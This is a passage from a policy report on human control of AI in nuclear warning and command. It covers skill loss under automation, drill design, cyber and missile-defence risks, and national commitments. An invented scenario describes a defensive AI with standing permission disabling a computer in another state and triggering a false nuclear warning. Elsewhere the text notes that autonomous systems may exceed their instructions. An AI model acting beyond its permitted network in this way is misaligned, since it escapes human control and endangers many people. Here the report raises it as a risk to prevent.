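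Automation also leaves operators badly prepared for those emergencies. Skills deteriorate without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of monitoring. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also start without knowing what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to find this out, which is about as long as the total warning of an intercontinental missile attack. Asking people to watch the automation more closely does not help much, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

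Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in. It is hard to justify a budget for drills when a system hasn't failed for years.

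### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are a useful comparison for nuclear crews because they too train in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, could still handle the aircraft well. When they flew by hand from the basic instruments, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses as they approached the airport area.

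They did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Without the flight computer, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

The experimenters also disabled the system that announces instrument faults and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 remarked that something was wrong. Five never checked the other cockpit altimeters, which were working, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar faults. Airlines face a similar criticism in slides from NASA for rehearsing each kind of abnormal event with a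 single example.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they became used to automation, so some of these weaknesses may predate it. Two other studies suggest that the pilots' manual flying skills had declined more than this test could detect. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured how precisely 126 randomly selected pilots flew a manual approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

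Launch crews will probably keep their skills better than warning officers will. Checking a printed code and acting together with a partner is a short, fixed routine, like the well-learned actions that pilots retained. A warning officer has to compare sources and notice when a sensor that should have detected something has reported nothing, which is closer to the navigation and fault-finding that pilots did badly. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots who went four months without flying lost much of this kind of skill but little of their ability to control the aircraft.

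### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience.

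*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to this result. The two groups of patients differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and two other measures did not fall significantly. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, which weakens the first objection. The third is more troubling, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

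A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% after it. Statistically, the results are still compatible with a real fall of about five percentage points. The experienced doctors also did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors improved with AI and showed no significant loss or gain afterwards.

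If the Polish effect is real, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less able, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues also describe it as an effect on behaviour. The difference matters for a fallback because a careless officer might recover as soon as an alarm sounds, while one who has lost the skill needs weeks of retraining that nobody can provide during an attack. Doctors also get far more practice than warning officers can, since they find an adenoma in about one patient in four.

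### People who learn with AI from the start

Testing Bainbridge's worry about later generations requires evidence from people who never learned the work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those randomly assigned to use AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the work significantly faster. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for arithmetic problems solved fewer and skipped more after the researchers took it away.

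Some evidence points the other way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), people who studied with AI gained about a quarter more from a session than those who studied without it, and some of the advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and finds a plausible reason their results differ. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to keep what they had learned, while people who had it do the work did not. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may simply have asked better questions. None of these experiments establishes lasting skill loss, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

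None of them involved a military watch either. Warning officers and launch crews have an advantage over most of these groups, because training for rare events is already a large part of their job. But that training keeps them able to work without the AI only if they do it with the AI switched off. An officer who rehearses simulated attacks with the software running gets better at working with the software. The experiments suggest an easy precaution, teaching new officers to assess a warning by hand before they see the AI do it.

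### How the US Navy brought back the sextant

The US Navy let its training in celestial navigation lapse and later rebuilt it. This fallback uses a sextant to work out a ship's position from the sun and stars. According to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the academy cut its full course in 1998, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006. The Global Positioning System (GPS) could place a ship within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within a mile and a half. Rear Admiral Michael White, then in charge of the Navy's training, told NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that young officers had to learn a complex electronic system and that "we don't have infinite training time".

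Officers later became concerned that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Ships' navigators began training to navigate by the stars again in 2011. The academy followed in 2015, but with only three hours of instruction (Arneson 2015, *Charting a New Course*). That was enough to teach the theory, but not to make anyone good with a sextant.

By then many of the people who could have taught celestial navigation were gone. A retired captain had founded a private group in the 1980s to stay in touch with celestial navigators in case the country needed teachers in an emergency. It peaked at more than 500 members and disbanded in 2002 because, the captain told AP, the old navigators had all died. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, however, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Navy.

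The Navy has since expanded the training. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the course for ships' navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and that ships crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation. The course supervisor says crews boast of navigating 3,000 miles without GPS. These are the Navy's own accounts and include no measurements of the crews' accuracy.

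A state that let its skill in manual missile warning lapse would find it harder to recover than celestial navigation, because it could not relearn the skill from a merchant navy. Navigators can also check a star sighting against GPS within minutes and learn from the error. Warning officers could practise in a similar way on the rocket launches that satellites routinely detect, assessing each one from the direct sensor data before they look at the AI's answer.

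### The WARP Act

Nobody has published measurements of how fast military personnel lose skills when they work with AI. On 4 June 2026, U.S. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (WARP Act), which would require the secretary of defense to find out. In *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by Kelly's office, Cotton says that military advantage will depend both on using AI as much as possible and on being able to carry on when it fails.

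The bill would require the Pentagon to identify the jobs in which skills are most likely to fade and hardest to recover. Researchers would have to measure people's performance before they start using AI, while they use it routinely, after it is taken away, and while they return to their original level. The Pentagon would also compare people who regularly use AI with people who do the same tasks without it. The bill's definition of degraded operations includes situations in which AI is only partly working, compromised or under attack.

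The assessment would have to begin by 1 August 2027. Congress's defence committees would receive a first report within a year of the bill becoming law and the results of the long-term studies within three years. If the bill became law in December 2026, the Pentagon could start as late as August 2027 with its first report due four months later, which is enough time to list vulnerable jobs but not to measure much.

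The bill had not left committee by late July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WARP Act of 2026* (2026). It may not need to pass separately. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) announced in June that the 2027 defence authorisation bill, which Congress had yet to pass, included key provisions from it, among them the assessment of how AI affects essential skills.

The WARP Act's research design would suit nuclear crews well if the research starts early, although the Act does not mention them and would not require anyone to hold a drill. Once every warning centre uses AI, researchers can no longer measure how officers performed before it arrived or compare them with a group that works without it. Much of the American nuclear command system does not yet have modern AI, so Strategic Command and NORAD could take baseline measurements now.

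### What a drill programme should contain

A degraded-mode drill is an exercise in which a crew does its job with named systems unavailable or untrusted. Switching everything off is the obvious version, but the pilots with the faulty altimeter had trouble with an instrument that was still running. A serious programme needs at least three kinds of drill:

| Drill | What changes | What the crew knows beforehand | What the crew must do |
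|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | All machine learning at one centre goes off during normal duty, including in phones and network defences, while other centres keep theirs | Nothing | Assess real events correctly and on time |
| False output | At a training site, the AI keeps running but gives wrong or incomplete reports | That it is a drill, but not what is wrong | Find the contradiction in the direct sensor data and call another post |
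| Whole chain | Officers, launch crews and a stand-in for the leader go from warning to order to cancellation without AI | The date, but not whether the simulated attack is real or a false alarm | Decide on the evidence, and cancel as fast as they can order |

An outage drill can safely be unannounced because it doesn't simulate an attack. In the other two drills, the crew must know that it is a drill, or someone may act on a false warning. Instructors can still keep the details secret and change them every time, so that crews learn to investigate faults instead of memorising one example of each.

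**Pass marks.** The scenarios must include both attacks and false alarms, or a crew could pass by always giving the same answer. It also takes many drills to measure accuracy. If a crew makes the wrong judgement in a share *p* of drills, then

chance of getting *n* drills in a row right = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, this chance first falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. A crew that drilled once a month would need almost five years without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs in fewer than one drill in twenty. Twenty crews could show this for the group as a whole in three months. It therefore makes sense to judge accuracy across the whole force, and to pass or fail a single crew on things an instructor can see in every drill, such as whether the officer looked at the direct sensor data and how long the cancellation took.

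**Frequency.** Pilots in the 1971 study had lost much of their fault-finding skill after four months, so a yearly exercise is too rare. Monthly drills for warning officers would leave some margin, and launch crews could probably manage with fewer. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift. Warning officers could get the same kind of practice by assessing routine rocket launches without AI. Measurements of recovery time, like those in the WARP Act, would be a better basis for choosing the interval.

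**Minimum staffing.** A centre should have enough people on every shift to run the fallback, even if the AI needs fewer. Suppose checking a warning by hand takes 24 minutes of work in total, which several people can share, and the leader needs the result in six minutes. The shift then needs four people, because two would take 12 minutes. If each person works 35 hours a week, keeping four on duty around the clock takes about 19 staff, and keeping two takes about 10. With these invented numbers, the fallback costs nine extra salaries per centre, which is little compared with the price of a warning satellite.

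**Who sees the results.** Drill results are reliable only if crews can fail without ruining their careers. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that promotion depended on perfect scores. Instructors should therefore use individual mistakes for training and send only pooled results to people outside the command, such as independent reviewers and the legislature's defence committees. Another of Kelly's bills would create a Pentagon database of AI failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, and drill failures would belong in it. The leader should also take part in some drills, because a president who has never worked without the AI's summary will not know what to ask for when it is missing.

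### Costs and the risk of a misread exercise

The main drawback of fallback training is the time it takes, as Rear Admiral White's explanation for dropping celestial navigation suggests. It leaves crews fewer hours to train on the system they use every day, and a commander could reasonably prefer to prepare for the likely case. The two kinds of training do overlap, however. The Navy's instructors found that students who had learned to navigate by hand were better at noticing when the electronic display was wrong, and warning officers need the same ability while the AI is running. The evidence on skill loss, much of it from small or disputed studies, may also exaggerate the problem. If so, crews would do well in the first year of drills, and the command could then hold fewer of them.

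Drills can also cause false alarms, as NORAD's simulated attack did in 1979. Simulated attacks should therefore run only on equipment that is not connected to the live warning system.

Another state may also misread a drill. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. A drill without AI could look especially alarming, because a state planning to start a war might practise the same way if it expected cyberattacks at the outset. To lower this risk, states can do most of the practice indoors, keeping bombers and airborne command posts on the ground and sending no test orders by radio.

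Whole-chain drills are harder to hide, and announcing them in advance is safer. But announcements let an adversary know when a centre will be working more slowly, so only one centre should drill at a time, and governments should postpone drills during a crisis.

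## Missile defence, cyber operations and other strategic weapons

Even if a state keeps people in charge of every step from warning to launch, another state's non-nuclear weapons can push it towards nuclear war. A cyberattack can blind its satellites, and a conventional missile can destroy its silos. A drone that strays too close to a mobile launcher may convince the state's leaders that a first strike has begun. Strategic weapons, in the broad sense, are those that can destroy or disable a state's nuclear forces, leadership or society, with or without nuclear warheads. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) argues that discussion of new technology has focused too narrowly on AI inside nuclear command, and that mixing conventional and nuclear missions is arguably more worrying.

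### Entanglement

Specialists call the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces entanglement. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses the word for all interactions between the two, including shared sensors, communications links and bases. American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for a nuclear attack and also alert defences against conventional missiles. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an enemy who finds one cannot tell which it has. States have reasons to keep their forces mixed, since separating them would cost Russia a lot of money and China may think that the mixture discourages American attacks on its conventional missiles.

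In a conventional war, these shared systems would be early targets. NSI (2021), a research firm that advises the US military, found that American, Russian and Chinese doctrine all call for attacks on command systems in space and on land. Acton and colleagues describe how such attacks could escalate. China might destroy an American warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, and Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. If the United States destroyed Russian warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing its land-based missiles for launch so it could fire them quickly if its radars then failed or detected an attack. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 threatened a nuclear response to attacks on command and warning systems.

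An attack on a shared satellite can be dangerous even if it causes no false alarm. Losing a satellite makes leaders expect the worst, so they are more likely to believe the next false alarm from their remaining sensors.

These problems existed before modern AI, but SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) expects AI to make them worse, especially if either side believes that AI has made a conventional attack more likely to succeed. AI can also begin an attack before anyone has checked what else the target is used for. How far people can prevent that depends on the weapon.

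| Weapon | Time for a person to decide | What a mistake could do | Feasible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | Destroy an aircraft or a harmless rocket, or miss a real missile | Human on the loop, within limits set beforehand |
| Cyber operations | Less than a second for some defence, weeks or more for most attacks | Blind a warning system, or appear to be an attempt to do so | Automatic defence inside a state's own network, human in the loop for anything outside it |
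| Conventional and anti-satellite strikes | Usually hours or days, but minutes against a moving launcher | Destroy nuclear forces or sensors by accident | Human in the loop for each target |
| Uncrewed nuclear delivery systems | As long as needed before departure, perhaps none afterwards | Deliver a warhead after the reason for sending it has gone | Human decision before departure, or a ban |

### Missile defence

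A missile travelling at 2 kilometres a second arrives 50 seconds after a radar detects it 100 kilometres away. In that time, an operator who needs 20 seconds to judge each target can judge two, and a serious attacker will send more. Requiring a person to approve every interception would therefore make many defences useless. According to Axios, the House bill on autonomous weapons exempts missile defence from its requirement for human oversight.

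This is a reasonable exception for a local defence. The interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, and a mistake does limited harm, though it can kill people, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 did. Commanders can decide where and when the automatic mode is on, keep civilian air routes out of its area and give an operator a way to stop it.

The exception should not cover what happens after the interceptors fire. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists false-positive launch decisions in missile defence among the risks of military AI. If software mistakes a harmless object for a warhead and fires, officers at a nuclear command post may take the firing as confirmation of an attack, even though it results from the same error. Officers assessing a warning should give an automatic interception no weight until they have seen the sensor data that triggered it.

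Defences in space are a harder case. In January 2025 President Trump announced the Golden Dome, a large expansion of American air and missile defence. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, fears in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) that Starlink communications satellites could carry interceptors, lasers or jammers for it, though no such plan is known. Interceptors in orbit would be most useful during the few minutes when a missile's engines are burning, when a test or a satellite launch can look much like an attack. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), China test-fired a missile into the Pacific in July 2026. An automatic orbital defence that mistook such a test for an attack would destroy another nuclear power's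 missile in peacetime. A government could avoid this by keeping the automatic mode off unless a named official had switched it on for a limited period.

China and Russia also worry that an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences would then stop the few that survived. Even perfect human control over those defences would not reduce this worry, which might grow if the defences worked better.

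### Cyber operations that reach nuclear command

Defending a network usually leaves people much less time to make decisions than attacking one. Malicious code can spread through a network faster than an operator can read an alert, so some defensive actions have to be automatic. An attack on a well-protected military network usually needs long preparation. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022. If that is right, the Americans had three years for a person to approve each step. AI may shorten this preparation considerably. An article in War on the Rocks warns that highly automated tools could threaten even nuclear-powered submarines while they are in port for maintenance. But even if AI finds a weakness faster, the attacker does not have to exploit it immediately.

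Mistakes are likely because spying and sabotage begin in the same way. Acton and colleagues point out that the victim may think code is a weapon when it was written only to collect intelligence. The following invented example shows how such a mistake could lead to a false nuclear warning during a dispute between two nuclear-armed states, A and B.

1. B's intelligence service has hidden code in a ground station that relays data from A's warning satellites. The code only copies data.
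2. A's defensive AI finds the code and cannot tell what it is for. It disconnects the station. It also has standing permission to stop attacks at their source, so it disables the computer in B that controls the code.
3. B's armed forces were using the same computer centre to carry data from a warning radar. The radar picture disappears from B's command post, and B's officers conclude that A is attacking their warning system.
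4. B moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them.
5. A's analysis software now has three facts: an intrusion into the warning network, missing satellite data and missile launchers on the move. It reports that B is probably preparing a nuclear strike.
6. One of A's remaining satellites detects a bright reflection. On a quiet day officers would dismiss it, but now they convene an attack conference.

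Nobody in either state has ordered an attack. A's officers may not know that their own defensive program cut off the satellite data. A rule that automatic defences may act only inside their own network would have stopped this sequence at step 2. A would have lost the chance to disable the other computer immediately, but disconnecting the station had already stopped the spying there. At step 5, the officers needed a log of everything their own software had recently disconnected, and someone responsible for checking it before they interpreted missing data as hostile.

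### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, proposed rules for such incidents in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and the country it attacked would struggle to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

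Jiang proposed red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposed protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of meaningful human control. Without that definition, both governments could agree to the same wording but allow their systems very different degrees of autonomy.

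Sisson's rule is attractive mainly because it restricts governments so little. They could still launch cyberattacks on nuclear command, provided that a person ordered them. For the same reason, the rule covers only part of the danger. SIPRI distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without foreseeing that it will cross the other side's threshold. The rule addresses accidental escalation, but an officer who deliberately disabled a communications satellite to win a naval battle, unaware that it also carried nuclear orders, would be complying with it. Jiang's paper of May 2026 goes further, suggesting that China and the United States explore promises not to attack each other's AI systems within nuclear command at all, whether by hacking them or corrupting their data, and look for ways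 to recognise and avoid equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

The word "start" also needs a precise definition. A software agent sent to disrupt an enemy's air force may, hours later, find its own way into a network that carries nuclear orders. A human started that operation but never chose the target. Article 36 addressed the same problem with armed robots by requiring human control over each individual attack. In cyber operations, this would require an agent to stop and get human approval before entering a new network that might be part of nuclear command. Automatic retaliation by a defensive program would also count as starting an attack.

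The hotline has drawn more doubt than the red lines. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Freeman expects that nobody in the Chinese system will want to talk until the leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could be over within minutes. A hotline might work better if duty officers on both sides had permission in advance to send one kind of message, such as "we did not order this and are investigating". Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

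### Strikes on nuclear forces and "left of launch"

American officers call an attack on a missile before it is fired "left of launch", because it falls to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who were looking for cheaper ways to defend against missiles. The methods include cyberattack, electronic jamming and sabotage, and the magazine reports that the Obama administration used such methods to disrupt North Korean missile tests. In 2019 a Trump administration review made such attacks part of missile defence, alongside interceptors. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and calling it defence would not reassure the state whose missiles were the target.

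AI matters here because striking first requires a prediction. Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which some 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. This sounds good, but launches are rare. Suppose that a program judged correctly 78% of the time, whether or not a launch was coming, and that a launch really was coming on 1 occasion in 100. Out of 10,000 occasions it would flag 78 of the 100 real launches and 2,178 of the 9,900 false ones, so

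chance that a flagged launch is real = 78 / (78 + 2,178) ≈ 3.5%

The company's figure covers all its predictions, so its accuracy on launches alone could be higher or lower. The same tools can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had identified activity at Pakistani bases as harmless when others might have taken it for nuclear escalation.

AI may have a more lasting effect by making nuclear forces easier to find. In an article quoted by The New Republic, Shanahan called the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces continuously especially destabilising. The Arms Control Association expects truck-mounted missiles to become vulnerable before submarines do, because swarms of reconnaissance drones and software that combines radar, satellite and electronic data could find them fairly soon, while the technology for searching the oceans is still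 immature. A state that relied on such missiles might respond by putting more warheads on weapons it could launch on warning. Its leaders would then have less time to decide, even if they had carefully kept AI out of their own command system.

People usually have enough time to control these strikes. Staff choose fixed targets such as radars and command posts well in advance, and can record what else each one does. Satellites follow predictable orbits. Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse* warns that long-range hypersonic gliders could make warning sensors likelier targets, since a state that fires gliders has a reason to destroy whatever can track them, but planners would still know this before the war. Mobile launchers are harder to handle because they may drive away in ten minutes. Letting a drone choose the target makes the attack faster, but the drone might destroy a nuclear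 missile that it had mistaken for a conventional one. Requiring human approval for every such target will let some launchers escape, and in a war between nuclear powers that loss is worth accepting.

The United States is reorganising to buy and use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that a preparatory project will move purchasing decisions closer to frontline units and test weapons in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo of 3 December set October 2027 as the target for establishing the command, though its support in Congress is uncertain. The announcement gave the command no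 nuclear role. The risk is indirect, because a frontline unit that buys drones to find missile trucks has little reason to ask whether some of the trucks carry nuclear missiles. Strategic Command could review such purchases and the rules for using the drones.

### Poseidon and other uncrewed nuclear weapons

Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The World Economic Forum (2018) described it, soon after Russia announced it, as a drone that could guide itself across oceans to destroy a large city. An underwater weapon avoids missile defences, which would appeal to a government that doubts whether missiles that survived an attack could get through. Russia's crewed submarines are already hard to find, but their missiles would still have to pass those defences.

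Even at 100 kilometres an hour, an underwater vehicle would need more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. An intercontinental missile, which nobody can recall either, arrives within about half an hour. During the vehicle's journey, the warning might turn out to be false or the two sides might agree to a ceasefire, but a message cancelling the attack might never arrive because radio travels poorly through seawater. The designers could make the vehicle stop unless it received a fresh order, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming the order. This is a severe form of the always/never problem, and there is no crew on board to use their judgement.

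If Russia sent such vehicles out on patrol, the decision to attack would be even less clear. Sending a vehicle out would no longer be the order to attack, so the vehicle would need a later signal that war had begun. If its own software supplied that signal, no person would make the final decision. The Arms Control Association wants binding rules requiring any autonomous weapon to switch itself off when it loses radio contact with its controllers. A weapon meant to cross an ocean at depth could hardly follow such a rule.

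Jiang proposes a staged ban on uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first keep these platforms out of disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other states about a worldwide ban, and finally discuss a treaty. The plan could be easy to agree on because neither state is known to have a weapon like Russia's Poseidon, but it would not restrict Poseidon until Russia joined. The ban would also need to define "uncrewed platform", because every ballistic missile is uncrewed. One possible test is whether the vehicle can wait, or change its route or target, after people have released it. This test would cover Poseidon and exclude ordinary ballistic missiles, but negotiators would still have to settle whether it covers cruise missiles that adjust their course in flight.

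### How wide should "strategic" be?

Strategic weapons should be defined broadly because any of these weapons could start a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch. Some official language is already broad. In March 2026, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The statement is easy to support because it does not specify which systems are relevant.

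A definition that covers only nuclear weapons and their command systems is more likely to win agreement than a broader one. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told the South China Morning Post in July 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, but that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear command. Broader limits have a poor record. Acton and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a successor to New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, should also count long-range gliders, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

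The wide definition also has a practical weakness. Almost any long-range missile, and a great deal of software, can damage something a nuclear force depends on, so a rule for all of them would cover most of a modern armed force. Governments would either refuse it or interpret it so loosely that it lost its value for nuclear weapons as well. Jiang's wish to protect banks and hospitals is humane, but those protections belong in a separate agreement, and nuclear talks need not wait for it.

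It seems better to define the scope of human control by target than by weapon. People would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, and on any attack, by whatever means, against another state's nuclear forces, warning sensors or command links. This rule would cover a conventional missile aimed at a warning radar but not one aimed at a bridge. Local missile defences could stay automatic. States would keep the ability to make the attacks the rule covers. The United States in particular will not give it up while its strategy includes destroying enemy missiles before launch.

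This approach would be hard to apply because states would have to know which targets the rule covers, and many of those locations are secret. China may prefer the uncertainty if it thinks this protects its conventional missiles. States could start with targets that are already visible, such as large warning radars and known early-warning satellites, and require human approval whenever a target might be part of a nuclear force.

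## What states have promised so far

Nuclear-armed states' public commitments mostly concern their own nuclear weapons, and they differ over how much of the chain from warning to launch people must control. In January 2021, a US commission on artificial intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. By July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, seven governments had made similar statements. They are the five nuclear powers that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), plus India and Pakistan. The association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

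The association has collected the official wording, which varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The Russian sentence is an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording is less reliable than that of the others.

| Source | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons as a whole |
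| France, Britain and the United States, joint NPT paper, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Warning and advice, the decision, and carrying it out |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Pakistan, comment to the UN on military AI | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
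| China, arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, speech at the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, including some short of use |
| United States, NPT report, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning and advice, the decision, and carrying it out |
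| Russia, NPT report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Everything nuclear, in general terms |

### Deciding, informing and executing

The most important difference between the joint paper of 2022 and the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 is which steps people must control. The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the joint paper, France, Britain and the United States also promised human control over the steps that inform and execute that decision. A state might have an AI that merges all the satellite and radar data into one assessment and ranks the possible strikes, and software that launches the missiles without a crew once the leader picks a strike. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision, but probably not with the joint paper, because people would also have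 to control the assessment, the ranking and the launch.

Biden and Xi's narrower wording might permit the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, in which a machine authorises a response the president chose in peacetime. It does not specify when a person must decide, so a government could argue that the president had already decided. Under the 2022 wording, a person would also have to take part in assessing the attack.

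The United States had made the broader promise two years before Biden met Xi, so China probably would not agree to more than the narrower one. The broader promise has since gained a little support. The Blueprint for Action, issued at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, repeats it almost word for word. Pakistan and the three governments that wrote the original paper endorsed the Blueprint.

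Even the broader promise has two weak points. Each government can decide which actions are "critical", and could easily leave out software that discards most of the sensor data before anyone sees the rest. "Involvement" also requires little. An officer who watches a screen of filtered data is involved in informing the leader, but has no independent information with which to challenge the filter.

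The American wording has changed slightly between administrations. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 drops those four words and adds "in all cases". The new version could be stronger, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or weaker, because a single person somewhere between the sensors and the president might satisfy it. For example, if software did the whole attack assessment and an officer read the result aloud, the Pentagon could reply to critics that there was a human in the loop. The 2022 text would let them object that nobody controlled the assessment itself. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, which is probably what its drafters intended.

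Both American texts also cover decisions to end nuclear use, which none of the other statements mention. This promise supports the cancelling of orders, which took longer than any other step in the false alarms of 1980.

The remaining statements are looser:

- China's white paper gives the purpose of human control as preventing "unauthorized actions". That addresses a weapon that fires without an order. But a leader who believes a false warning and orders a launch has authorised it.
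- Russia's report describes what Russia already does and makes no promise about the future. Even Perimeter would fit the description if duty officers had to launch the command rockets, as Hoffman reports.
- Britain's "political control" at all times sits awkwardly with its letters of last resort. A submarine captain who opens the letter is following a prime minister's decision, but no politician can change it by then.
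- Pakistan is the only one of the seven to use the word "meaningful". Its sentence supports a principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, a term that in the NPT means the five recognised powers and therefore excludes Pakistan.

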